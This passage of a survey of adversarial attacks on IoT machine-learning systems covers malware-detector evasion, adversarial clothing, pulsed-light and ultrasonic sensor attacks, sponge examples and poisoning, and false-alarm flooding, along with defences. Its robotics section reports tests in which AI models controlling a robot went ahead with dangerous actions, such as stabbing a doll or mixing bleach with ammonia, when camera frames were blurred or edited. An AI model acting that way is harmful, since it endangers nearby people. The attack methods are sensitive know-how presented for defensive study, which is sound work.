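Programs are harder to alter safely than traffic, since one wrong byte can stop a file from running. Many IoT malware detectors use a control flow graph, a map of a program where each node is a block of instructions and each edge is a possible jump between blocks. In *Examining Adversarial Learning against Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems*, Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 23 measurements of such graphs, taken from 2,281 malicious and 276 benign programs. Its accuracy was 97%, though a model that labeled every program as malware would have reached 89%.

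Standard feature-space attacks, including PGD, fooled this detector up to 100% of the time. One of them changed only four measurements on average, but a working program might not be able to have the altered values. The team therefore also tried merging a benign program into the malicious one, which changes the malware's graph but preserves its function. Larger benign programs hid more of the malware. A graph of 2 nodes hid 7.67% of it, one of 24 nodes hid 95.48%, and one of 455 nodes hid all of it.

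Merging programs this way requires the malware's source code, which its author has but researchers usually lack. For that reason, Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings*, did not turn their graph changes into working programs. They also tested detectors built from 5,295 IoT programs against cruder changes that need no source code. These included packing, which compresses a program into one that unpacks itself when it runs, and padding, which appends extra bytes to the file.

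Most of the research detectors treated packing as a sign of malware, so they still caught most packed malware but also flagged packed benign programs. One detector, which reads a file's bytes as an image, correctly classified every benign program before packing but only 4% of them after. The image-based detectors still caught 85% to 100% of padded malware.

Commercial antivirus engines, by contrast, rarely flagged benign programs, but packing cut one engine's malware detection rate from 99.5% to 35%, and padding cut another's from 98% to 24%. An attacker could make either change in seconds with no knowledge of machine learning.

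More recent attacks search for effective changes automatically. In *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Hrdonka and Jureček (2026) repeatedly applied up to 12 kinds of change to Linux programs and kept the versions for which the detector had the lowest confidence. The detector was MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes. Of the 155 malicious files that MalConv originally detected, 105 (67.74%) evaded it after the changes. Adding text typical of benign programs worked best, wherever in the file it was placed.

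Their files were for the processors in ordinary computers and servers, but many IoT devices use other kinds of processors. Hrdonka and Jureček cite one attack, ADVeRL-ELF, that modifies IoT malware for ARM processors by adding instructions that do nothing. It succeeded 59.5% of the time.

Adversarial samples transfer between models less reliably for malware than for images. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) reports that programs altered to fool one detector are generally less effective against others, and that combining detectors can reduce the damage. Hrdonka and Jureček mention earlier work in which one tool evaded the FireEyeNet detector 76.6% of the time but MalConv only 8.4%. A gateway with enough memory may therefore gain more from running two dissimilar detectors than from running a single, slightly more accurate one.

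### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. In its usual form, the developer looks for parameters that minimise the loss under the worst change within the budget:

minimise over θ the sum of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The developer approximates the inner maximum by running an attack, usually PGD, throughout training. With 40 PGD steps, each training step needs about 41 gradient computations instead of one. A manufacturer can do this work on its own servers, and the finished model runs no slower on the device.

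Training the example detector on an altered flow helps it catch that flow but brings it closer to flagging a benign one. The altered flow (0.55, 0.15, 0.55) evaded the detector with p = 0.46. If the developer labels this flow as an attack and takes one training step of size 1, the weights become 4.30, 2.08 and −2.70, and the bias becomes −0.46. The detector now flags the altered flow, with z = 0.72. But z for the benign flow (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) rises from −1.0 to −0.19, just below the detection threshold of 0. FGSM can also still hide the original malicious flow, although it now needs a budget of 0.33 instead of 0.23.

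*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial training made malware detectors more robust to changes in raw bytes. Attackers have since begun changing a program's structure, which produces examples that training against byte changes does not include. MalGuise reroutes function calls in Windows malware through added code and searches for the calls whose rerouting best fools the detector. *PhantomCall* (2026) alters the graph of which functions call which.

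Debicha and colleagues say that adversarial training generally lowers accuracy on benign inputs and requires heavy computation, but they do not measure either effect. Retraining may not help at all against phantom states, because that weakness lies in how the system divides time into segments before the classifier receives any input.

A developer can instead rule out some attacks by design. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes monotonic models, whose score cannot fall when an attacker makes certain specified changes to a program. If the model flags a program, it also flags every version those changes can produce, so adding harmless text, for example, would not help the attacker evade detection.

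This guarantee requires the detector to give up useful information. In the example detector, setting the weight for duration to 0 would make stretching a flow useless. But the benign flow's long duration helps mark it as benign, and without that weight its score rises to 0.8 and triggers a false alarm. The developer would have to readjust the remaining parameters.

### Detecting altered inputs

Another defence puts a filter in front of the unchanged classifier. Debicha and colleagues trained 13 small detectors, one for each traffic feature, to tell D2TC traffic from unaltered traffic. The filter combines their outputs, giving more weight to the detectors that caught more altered flows in testing.

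The better of the two combination methods raised average detection from 49% to 68% for nearest neighbours, from 53% to 70% for the random forest, from 52% to 63% for the decision tree and from 64% to 74% for XGBoost. At least a quarter of the altered attacks still got through. With the other method, detection fell from 50% to 39% for one pairing of substitute and defender, which is puzzling because the filter should only add detections. For every classifier except the decision tree, the filter did only slightly better than a single ordinary detector of adversarial inputs.

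With the filter, each decision takes about 2.3 times as long as with a single classifier. Debicha and colleagues consider this acceptable for real-time use, though a small gateway has less computing power to spare than a server. They do not report the filter's false positive rate, which matters because weighting the small detectors by how many altered flows they catch also gives more weight to those that flag too many flows.

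For malware, *DL-FHMC* looks for execution patterns that malicious IoT programs share. The idea is that merging a benign program into a malicious one changes the overall graph but leaves the malicious part recognisable.

Raj and colleagues note that many defences collapse under attacks adapted to them. In the phantom-state experiments, one monitor flagged flows whose packet gaps strayed beyond their usual variation. The attack keeps its shifts within that variation, so more than 91% of the altered traffic passed. Debicha and colleagues trained and tested their filter on the same attack, D2TC. An attacker who expected the filter could build a substitute for it as well as for the detector, and keep searching until a flow passed both.

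## Evasion through cameras, microphones and other sensors

An attacker in front of a sensor can change the scene, for example by wearing a printed pattern, or aim light or sound directly at the sensor. The pattern or signal must still work after passing through the air, the lens, the sensor and the camera's software.

### From a printed pattern to pixels

An attacker can use gradient-based search to find a pattern that hides a person in one photograph, but the pattern may fail when it is printed on a shirt or seen from a slightly different position. The printer can't match every colour on the screen, the cloth folds as the wearer walks, and evening light shifts the colours again. The camera also captures less detail at a distance. If it has 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, a torso half a metre wide fills about 96 pixels of that width at 5 metres, but only about ten at 50 metres. The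 camera's image signal processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a picture, then changes the pattern further by adjusting the brightness and colours.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by optimising the pattern for many simulated conditions at once:

maximise over δ the average of L(θ, t(x + δ), y), for t drawn from T.

Here δ is the pattern, and L, θ and y mean the same as in the attacks on traffic detectors. Each t is one simulated set of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and light level, and T is the full range of these sets. In practice, the attacker samples perhaps 30 sets at each step, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern. This takes about 30 times as much computation as optimising for a single view. Athalye and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 and used it to 3D-print a turtle that a vision model classified as a rifle.

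To see what the averaging does, suppose a shirt has two kinds of tile with brightness a and b, each between −1 (black) and 1 (white). A detector computes z = 2 + 4a − b and reports a person when z is at least 0. Up close, the attacker's best choice is a = −1 and b = 1, which gives z = −3. From far away, the camera blurs the tiles together, so the detector receives their average brightness, 0, for both a and b. This gives z = 2, and the detector reports a person. The attacker can instead minimize the average of z over the two distances, 2 + 2.75a + 0.25b, by making both kinds of tile black. Then z = −1 at either distance, so the shirt evades the detector at both, though by a smaller margin up close.

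The most effective pattern in this example is a plain black shirt, so a fair test of adversarial clothing has to measure how well ordinary dark clothing works too.

EOT prepares a pattern only for the simulated conditions, and a pattern that works well on average can still fail every time from some angles. A flat patch made for a fixed camera tends to lose its effect on a camera mounted on a robot's wrist, where the perspective keeps changing. RAND notes that many proposed attacks have questionable relevance to the real world.

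### Patterns on clothes and cars

Most of these patterns target object detectors, which draw a box around each object and give the box a confidence score. To hide a person, the pattern has to push the score of every overlapping box below the decision threshold, since one remaining box would reveal the wearer. This may be why attacks on detectors are less reliable than attacks on simple classifiers. *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models* describes an early set of patterned sweatshirts that worked about half the time against YOLOv2, an older detector.

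The largest recent effort is noRecognition, a project by the cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program paints a pattern, tests it against detection software, and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object underneath. Swearingen counts about 31 million tests so far. Paganini's *Project noRecognition* (2026) gives the figure as 31 million patterns, which would mean a much larger search if each pattern was tested several times.

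Most of the patterns are repeating tiles. Fast Company Middle East explains that a tile survives when the fabric is cut and shows up whichever part of the garment the camera captures. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on the amateur-radio blog hamradio.my, adds that the search penalises colours that textile printers can't produce and fine detail that would blur in printing.

Swearingen told reporters that the patterns can defeat all 11 open-source algorithms the project tested. According to hamradio.my's list, five of these detect people, four detect faces and two match a face to an identity. Hiding a body and preventing face recognition are different problems, as the show notes of Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* point out. A jacket that hides the wearer's body may leave their face visible.

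The garments did not defeat detectors every time. In simulation, those that covered the whole body hid the wearer from YOLOv5, a widely used public detector, in 90% of tests. Against a detector that the project had extracted from the software of commercial surveillance cameras, they worked in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). The second figure is the better guide to real products. The tests followed good practice by using people whose images had not been used in the optimisation.

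The project also scores a solid black garment of the same size and subtracts its success rate, to separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the body. However, hamradio.my reports the 61.7% as a plain rate of non-detection. If that is the figure before subtraction, the pattern's own effect is smaller.

Evidence from outdoor tests is much weaker. In August 2026, Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a roadside camera made by Flock, a supplier of number-plate readers. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said. TechSpot gives no detection rate and no comparison with the same car unwrapped, so the test shows at most that the pattern can work. Vehicle patterns usually work less well on the road than in simulation, because the print differs from the digital texture and the light keeps changing. The camera also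 still records the car, and a person reviewing the footage could easily spot it.

Paganini likewise describes significant gaps between simulation and real-world use. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) warns against relying on such clothing without serious testing, and adds that even a tested garment may stop working when the software changes. Swearingen seems to share part of this concern, since the project keeps its strongest patterns offline so that camera operators can't train on them. Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the result, as a Kickstarter campaign for the clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August.

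### Pulsed light against high-dynamic-range cameras

In the attacks above, the camera works properly and the detector fails. Pulsed light can spoil the picture before any model receives it.

Many cameras use temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to capture scenes with very bright and very dark parts. They take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and fuse them into one picture. Short exposures keep the detail in bright areas and long ones keep it in the shadows, but the fusion assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption by aiming a flashing lamp at the camera.

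Take exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds, a set of timings that the paper cites from a commercial sensor design. Under steady light, each exposure collects light in proportion to its length. If short pulses arrive every 10 milliseconds instead, the longest exposure catches five of them, the middle one catches one or none, and the shortest usually catches none. The exposures now disagree about how bright the scene is. The fused picture is

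I = H(X₁ + Q₁, …, Xₙ + Qₙ),

where X is what each exposure would have recorded without the attack, Q is the extra light that falls into it, and H is the camera's fusion and later processing. The attack needs the Q values to differ enough to upset H. The attacker doesn't need to know H, touch the camera or synchronise the lamp exactly with it.

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors, in low light, with the lamp 2 metres away. Their controls were a steady lamp of the same measured brightness and a lamp that flashed at random frequencies. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than under each control.

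| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (HDR not in use) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor Camera, Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |

These percentages overstate the attack's effect, because both controls add light to a dark room. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 68.2 under the steady lamp, 9.0 under attack, and 11.2 with no lamp. A typical frame from the unlit room would therefore also count as at least 80% darker than the control. The timing of the pulses does matter, since the same camera's frames were much brighter under the two control lamps. HDR fusion doesn't fully explain the darkening, because the camera without HDR also had frames at least 50% darker in 27% to 30% of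 cases, depending on the control.

The Wyze camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten attack trials and in none of the trials with other lamps. This might make the attack less appealing to a burglar.

The attack works mainly in the dark and at short range. In simulation, its effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it changed the picture by less than about 8% even at the closest distance. On the iPhone, raising the light at the camera from 0 to 239 lux, roughly the level in a well-lit living room, cut the median brightness change from 60 units to about 5.

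Domeke and colleagues also tried the lamp on a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a camera device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. They placed the lamp 3 metres straight ahead of the camera. The image area containing a traffic cone darkened by at least 50% in 23% of frames, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by up to 90.8%. With the cone or another target in place, OpenPilot displayed a red blocked path when there was no attack and no path during the attack. A pedestrian, however, appeared brighter and with more contrast, though with glare nearby. The car never moved, so the test doesn't show that OpenPilot would have driven into anything.

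### Ultrasound and lasers against voice assistants

A microphone can also turn a signal that nobody in the room hears into a spoken command. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *DolphinAttack*, using sound above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. The attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with a recorded command m(t):

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft),

where f is the frequency of the tone. An ideal microphone circuit would output a signal proportional to s, and a later filter would remove it as ultrasound. Real circuits also add a small amount of s². Squaring the signal produces the term

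½(1 + m(t))² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²,

which contains the command m(t) at its original, audible frequencies. The filter removes the ultrasound and lets the command through. Zhang and colleagues used this to activate assistants such as Siri and Alexa, but only from a distance of less than two metres.

Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, used a laser instead of sound to send commands to a microphone. They pointed the laser at the microphone and varied the laser's brightness in step with a command, and the microphone responded to the changing light as if it were sound. This worked from as far as 110 metres, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to hit the microphone's very small opening.

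In both attacks the microphone fails, while the speech model correctly recognises the command it receives. Adversarial training of the model would therefore help little. A spoken PIN for risky actions such as unlocking a door would help more, provided the attacker hasn't overheard it.

Later work has moved from home assistants to robots. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of physical sensor attacks on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and spoken or written instructions and output a robot's movements. Xiaoyu Ji and Wenyuan Xu, who worked on DolphinAttack, also contributed to this study. A false command to such a model could move a mechanical arm.

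### Robots that act on unclear images

Some robots take directions from a general-purpose vision-language model, which accepts text and images and is also available as a chatbot. Such models often refuse harmful requests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found in October that this caution did not carry over when a model controlled a two-armed robot. The paper's five unsafe tasks included ones with a doll and a toaster.

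The RoboSpoof tests, reported in November 2026, examined how models respond to misleading camera input. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports that five models took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The researchers requested five dangerous actions: stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll, lowering an electrical socket into water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing bleach with ammonia, and serving someone a drink from a bleach bottle. The correct response was always to refuse. The bottles were empty and the socket was not live.

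The researchers gave the models normal images in one condition and blurred every frame in another. In the third, they edited the video so that the objects seemed harmless. The doll and the socket became apples, the toaster became a pot, and the bottles of chemicals got ordinary drink labels.

| Images | Dangerous attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
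| Edited | 291 of 300 | 97% |

The result with edited images is less surprising. A model that receives a picture of an apple would be expected to follow an instruction to cut it, so the failure is in the video feed. An attacker would also need to control that feed, for example through a compromised camera, because the researchers did not change the real objects.

Blur is more worrying. It hid the signs of danger without adding false ones, and the models usually went ahead with the task instead of reporting that the object was unclear. Gemini 4 Argon did best, attempting the task in 45% of blurred trials, compared with 97% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini still attempted it in 85% of trials with edited images. A greasy lens or poor light might have a similar effect to blur without an attacker, although the tests only blurred the frames digitally.

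Another AI model judged the trials, and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the figures measure attempts, not accidents. The researchers recommend a safeguard that stops the robot when it lacks information, even if the user insists. This would help against blurred input but not against convincing fake input.

### Comparing sensors

A device with several sensors can compare their readings, but this helps only if the attack doesn't reach all of them. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that a device with several microphones should compare their signals, because a laser usually hits only one. This doesn't help against ultrasound, which fills the room and reaches every microphone. Having three cameras did not protect the RoboSpoof robot either, because the researchers altered all the images.

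Fooling several kinds of sensors at once is harder than fooling one. Domeke and colleagues point out that pulsed light doesn't affect radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so either might still detect a pedestrian. Neither can replace a camera for reading signs, lane markings or traffic lights. The system also has to detect that something is wrong, because a damaged video stream may still be valid as data and the software may keep using it.

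### Filtering before the failure

A filter has to act before the signal reaches the component that fails. A microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound, or a filter ahead of the amplifier, can block an ultrasonic command before it is converted to ordinary audible sound. After that, software can still look for traces that the conversion leaves in the recording, as Zhang and colleagues proposed.

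To defend against pulsed light, Domeke and colleagues compared each exposure's brightness with a clean or recent reference and left out any exposure that deviated too far. In 756 simulated night scenes, this caught every corrupted exposure and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the final picture's brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. However, the simulated attack always corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and a real lamp could corrupt others. The unoptimised program also added about 109 milliseconds per picture, but a camera recording 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each. The defence would have to run inside the camera's processor, which only the manufacturer can change.

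Printed patterns are harder to filter out. A developer can smooth or compress every image before it reaches the detector, but an attacker who expects this can add the same smoothing to the conditions simulated in expectation over transformation (EOT).

### Checks over time

A moving person appears in many frames, and a pattern has to work in nearly all of them if the system raises an alert after a single detection. If the person has a 61.7% chance of staying hidden in each frame, the chance of staying hidden in ten independent frames would be 0.8%. Consecutive frames are not independent because the angle and light barely change between them, so the true figure lies somewhere between 0.8% and 61.7%. Frames taken a few seconds apart would help the detector more than consecutive ones.

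The same rule increases false alarms. If a detector wrongly reports a person in 1% of empty frames, the chance of at least one false report in ten independent empty frames is 9.6%.

### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the answer. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) built one of the best known, *PatchCleanser*, for image classifiers. It runs the classifier several times with a mask over a different part of the image each time, choosing the positions so that at least one hides the whole patch. If all the answers agree, the system accepts that answer. If some disagree, it adds a second mask to check which answer stays the same. The proof applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks.

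On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. For 62.1% of images, it guaranteed the right answer against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

With a typical set of 36 mask positions, the classifier must run at least 36 times per image. At one image per second, a coin cell that would otherwise last nine months would last less than eight days. A server or a mains-powered gateway could handle the extra computation more easily, at least for important images, such as a face at a locked door.

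The guarantee also holds only for patches up to the chosen size. A mask large enough to cover a patterned shirt would also cover much of the person the camera is supposed to detect.

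## Attacks on availability: energy, delay and false alarms

Attackers can drain a device's battery or delay its answers by making inputs take more computation to process. A fault predictor on a pump, for example, is useless if its battery is flat or its answers come too late, even if those answers are correct. Attackers can also make harmless traffic look malicious, so that an intrusion detector's operators are too busy with false alarms to look at the real attacks, even if the detector flags every one.

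### Why some inputs cost more than others

The small intrusion detector described earlier does the same few multiplications for every flow, so no input can increase its workload. Larger models often use computational shortcuts that depend on the input, and an attacker can look for inputs on which these shortcuts fail.

Some chips save work by skipping any multiplication by zero, and many networks set negative intermediate values, called activations, to zero. If 60% of a layer's activations are zero for a normal input but only 10% for a hostile one, the chip does 90% of the multiplications instead of 40%, or 2.25 times as many. A chip that never skips zeros does the same number of multiplications for both inputs. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that this is generally true of ordinary graphics processors.

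An early-exit network can stop partway through its layers once its confidence in a prediction is high enough. Suppose the first exit takes 20% of the full computation, 80% of inputs stop there, and the rest use the full network. The average input then uses 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 36% of the full computation. An attacker who keeps the confidence low at that exit forces the full computation every time, which is about 2.8 times the average.

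Object detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) sorts them, compares them and keeps the best. In the worst case it compares every pair, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. *Overload* (2023), an early attack on this step, points out that NMS takes negligible time on high-end graphics processors but substantial time on edge devices.

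Speech and translation models produce their output piece by piece, so a longer output costs more.

### Sponge examples

A sponge example is an input built to maximise energy use or delay. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. Their examples raised energy use and delay about 30-fold on language models, and slowed a cloud translation service's response from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the effect on language models came from longer inputs and outputs.

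For image models, the attacker tries to make as many activations as possible non-zero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two methods. One evolves random images by trial and error without access to the model, and the other follows gradients and needs full access. These methods may not be worth the effort, because images of a single colour have a similar effect. Gu, Gao and colleagues cite a later study that found at most about 3% more energy use on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results.

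Spiking neural networks are more exposed because their neurons communicate in brief pulses, and the energy they use is roughly proportional to the number of pulses. Manufacturers may choose them for always-on sensors because of this energy behaviour. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked three such networks, which recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and gestures, in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*. Inputs tailored one at a time raised the work per inference by 1.5 to 2.6 times and left at least 98% of predictions unchanged. But tailoring one gesture recording took about four minutes on a data-centre processor, which is far too slow for attacking a live sensor.

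A single fixed pattern added to every input avoids this problem, but it multiplied the work by only 1.09 to 1.24. It also cut accuracy by 5.6 to 10.35 percentage points, so users might notice the errors before the battery drain.

### Sponge poisoning

Sponge poisoning builds the extra cost into the model during training, so that every ordinary input becomes expensive. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, introduced it for attackers who control a few model updates, for example because a company has outsourced its training. For those updates, the attacker replaces the usual loss L with

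L(θ, x, y) − λE(θ, x),

where E approximates the number of non-zero activations and λ sets how much they count. Training minimises this expression, so it favours parameters that give correct answers with as many active units as possible. In simulations of a chip that skips zeros, control of 5% to 15% of the updates raised energy use by up to 1.57 times, with accuracy within 3 percentage points of the original.

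Measurements on real devices are scarcer. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) points out that early work on sponge attacks did not address devices with tight limits on energy and delay. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes an attack that increased battery consumption on phone processors such as the Snapdragon 845 and the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 without harming accuracy. It gives a range of 14% to 21% for battery consumption and attributes the weakness to accelerators' reliance on sparsity. If so, more efficient chips may be more vulnerable.

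The study closest to ordinary IoT products, *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025), is less convincing. Hasan and colleagues poisoned models that recognise a wearer's activity from motion sensors. Gu, Gao and colleagues put the extra energy use at about 4 times, falling to 1.3 times after pruning, which removes the less important weights or units. However, Hasan and colleagues measured energy on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and some readings were too small for their software to register. Such cards generally don't skip zeros, so it is unclear why the attack would raise energy use there. Poisoning 10% of the training data also reduced accuracy markedly.

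### What the extra energy does to a battery

A 2,000 mAh cell at 3.7 volts holds 2 × 3,600 × 3.7 = 26,640 joules. A device that runs one inference per second at 0.05 joules each would empty it in 6.2 days, ignoring other loads. An attack that raises the energy per inference by 30% would shorten that to 4.7 days. If the radio and sensors use as much energy as the model does before the attack, total consumption rises by only 15%, and the attack shortens battery life by 13% instead of 23%.

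Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimate that their fixed pattern would make the gesture network use an extra 25.5 kJ over a year at one inference per second, almost the energy in a full battery cell. The network normally uses about 9 millijoules per inference, which would empty the same cell in 34 days, and the attack would shorten this to about 31 days. The estimate is based on a published energy figure for each operation, not on measurements of a chip.

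Attackers can drain a battery by simpler means than a sponge attack. Kundu, Lin and Hammond (2017), in *Energy Attacks on Mobile Devices*, drained phone batteries with malicious apps and web pages. If an attacker makes a camera wake every second instead of its usual once a minute, it uses 60 times as much energy on inference, a far larger increase than any sponge attack on an image model has achieved.

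A sponge attack is harder to detect than ordinary denial of service. Ordinary denial of service relies on a high volume of requests, so an operator can count them and block the sender. A sponge example is a single valid input of normal size, and the model may even answer it correctly.

### Delay in cameras and split models

Attacks on NMS fill an image with phantom objects. One of them, Groundswell, raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time per image only rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. If a step normally takes a share f of the total time and the attack makes it A times slower, the whole system becomes

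1 + f(A − 1)

times slower. A step that takes 5% of the time and becomes 20 times slower therefore doesn't even double the total.

EVADE, a re-test described by Gu, Gao and colleagues, casts further doubt on these attacks. It covered four published attacks, seven hardware platforms and 15 versions of the YOLO detector. The attacks did not transfer between versions or model sizes, so the attacker would have to know exactly which model the camera runs. EVADE also measured NMS speed with artificial boxes and concluded that no attack could cause a delay of even 100 milliseconds on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach 2 seconds for YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second for YOLOv8, which passes fewer boxes to NMS. A cheap camera with an old model and no graphics processor is probably the most exposed.

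Newer detectors don't use NMS, but many systems then pass the detections to a tracker, which matches them with objects from earlier frames. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked the tracker in *TrackFlood* by adding one fixed pattern to every frame. They timed the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, an edge computer far more powerful than a microcontroller, and the detectors ran no slower. For two of the trackers, the table shows the total delay relative to normal and the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. The small pattern changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and the large one by at most 32.

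| Detector | Tracker | Small pattern | Large pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47×, 0% missed | 6.90×, 62% missed |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11×, 0% missed | 13.54×, 100% missed |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18×, 0% missed | 3.10×, 0% missed |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37×, 0% missed | 5.09×, 72% missed |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09×, 0% missed | 1.90×, 26% missed |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11×, 0% missed | 2.19×, 78% missed |

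The small pattern caused measurable but harmless delays. The attacker also had to know the model and change pixels between the camera and the detector, for example through compromised camera software. Someone with that access could stop the video instead.

Early exits matter most when a network is split between a device and the cloud. In a test of the DeepSloth attack, the device classified images when its confidence was high and sent the rest to the cloud. The attack sent at least 96% of images to the cloud and raised the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on two image collections. That was 22 times the normal delay for one collection and 1.5 times for the other, whose images were harder and often went to the cloud even without an attack. Accuracy also fell sharply, so this version of the attack would be easy to notice.

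GateDrain, a similar attack, also harms other users. It raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. In simulations of a server near its capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests grew by 2.3 to 12.8 times.

### Limits on energy, time and work

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends stopping any inference that exceeds a set energy or time limit and returning an error. This protects the battery, but the device produces no result for that input. A burglar who can trigger the limit on a door camera can therefore prevent it from analyzing that frame, so the device needs a safe response to an error, such as saving the image for later.

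Limiting the number of items avoids some of these errors if the limit applies before the step that takes the most computation. EVADE's main defence lowered the maximum number of boxes that NMS may return from 300 to 10, which reduced the number returned under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. This saves the tracker some work but does not speed up NMS, which has already made its comparisons by then. *TrackShield* (2026) limits what enters the tracker's matching step and also removes likely phantom objects. Under the SlowTrack attack, it cut tracking time on a Jetson AGX Orin from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 3.3 normally, but did not restore the tracker's accuracy.

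Any such limit can also discard real objects. In the *TrackFlood* tests, a limit of ten detections per frame nearly eliminated the delay for RT-DETR but kept only 42% of the detections in unaltered video. A limit is better suited to a doorbell camera, which rarely has ten people in view at once, than to a camera over a busy junction.

Developers can also retrain the detector to ignore phantom objects. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) did this and raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a smaller Jetson computer.

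Sponge poisoning needs a different check. Cinà and colleagues note that an attacker can tune the poisoning to stay below a known energy limit, and that repairing a poisoned model may cost more than most users can afford. But a manufacturer can measure each new model's energy use on the actual device before release and compare it with that of a model from a trusted source.

### Harmless messages that raise alarms

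Most attacks on intrusion detectors try to make malicious traffic look benign. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (January 2026), Ahsan and Liu instead used valid messages to raise a detector's false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign traffic it flags as malicious. The messages used MQTT, a common IoT protocol in which devices publish readings under named topics and a server forwards them to subscribers.

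The attacker must already control a device with permission to publish, but does not need to know the detector's design or training data. The device sends real sensor readings padded with spaces. The padding changes the message's length and a few related values, and the server accepts the message as normal.

Ahsan and Liu sent 83,016 such messages between two laboratory computers and gave the recorded traffic to four published detectors. One flagged 80.19% of the messages as attacks and the other three flagged all of them, often with high confidence. All four had correctly classified every MQTT message of this type in their test data as benign. That data, from the Edge-IIoTset collection, contained MQTT only in benign traffic, so the detectors may have learned to recognize only a narrow range of MQTT traffic.

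Some of the effect may come from a change of network rather than the padding, because the messages that the detectors passed came from Edge-IIoTset's network and the padded ones came from a different laboratory. One detector used no MQTT features and still flagged everything. Ahsan and Liu attribute this to the padding's effect on lower-level network values, but the change of network could also have contributed.

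### How much delay the false alarms cause

Ahsan and Liu estimated the harm by simulating a team that can investigate 120 alerts per hour and receives 115 to 119. When false alerts made up up to 16% of the total, the wait for genuine alerts grew from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a day.

They call this time both "cumulative" and "average". For an average alert to wait 9.49 hours, more than 1,100 others would have to be ahead of it, which is hardly possible when the team works faster than alerts arrive. If the figure is instead a total for the roughly 2,800 alerts in a day, the attack adds only two or three seconds to each.

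The simulation also keeps the total number of alerts fixed, so false alerts replace genuine ones, whereas a real attack would add false alerts to the genuine ones. If a team can handle 120 alerts per hour, 117 genuine alerts arrive per hour and the attacker adds 10, the backlog grows by 7 per hour. After a day, 168 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits 84 minutes. False alarms therefore threaten a team near its capacity, although the published figures measure that threat poorly.

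### Why retraining mixed up real attacks

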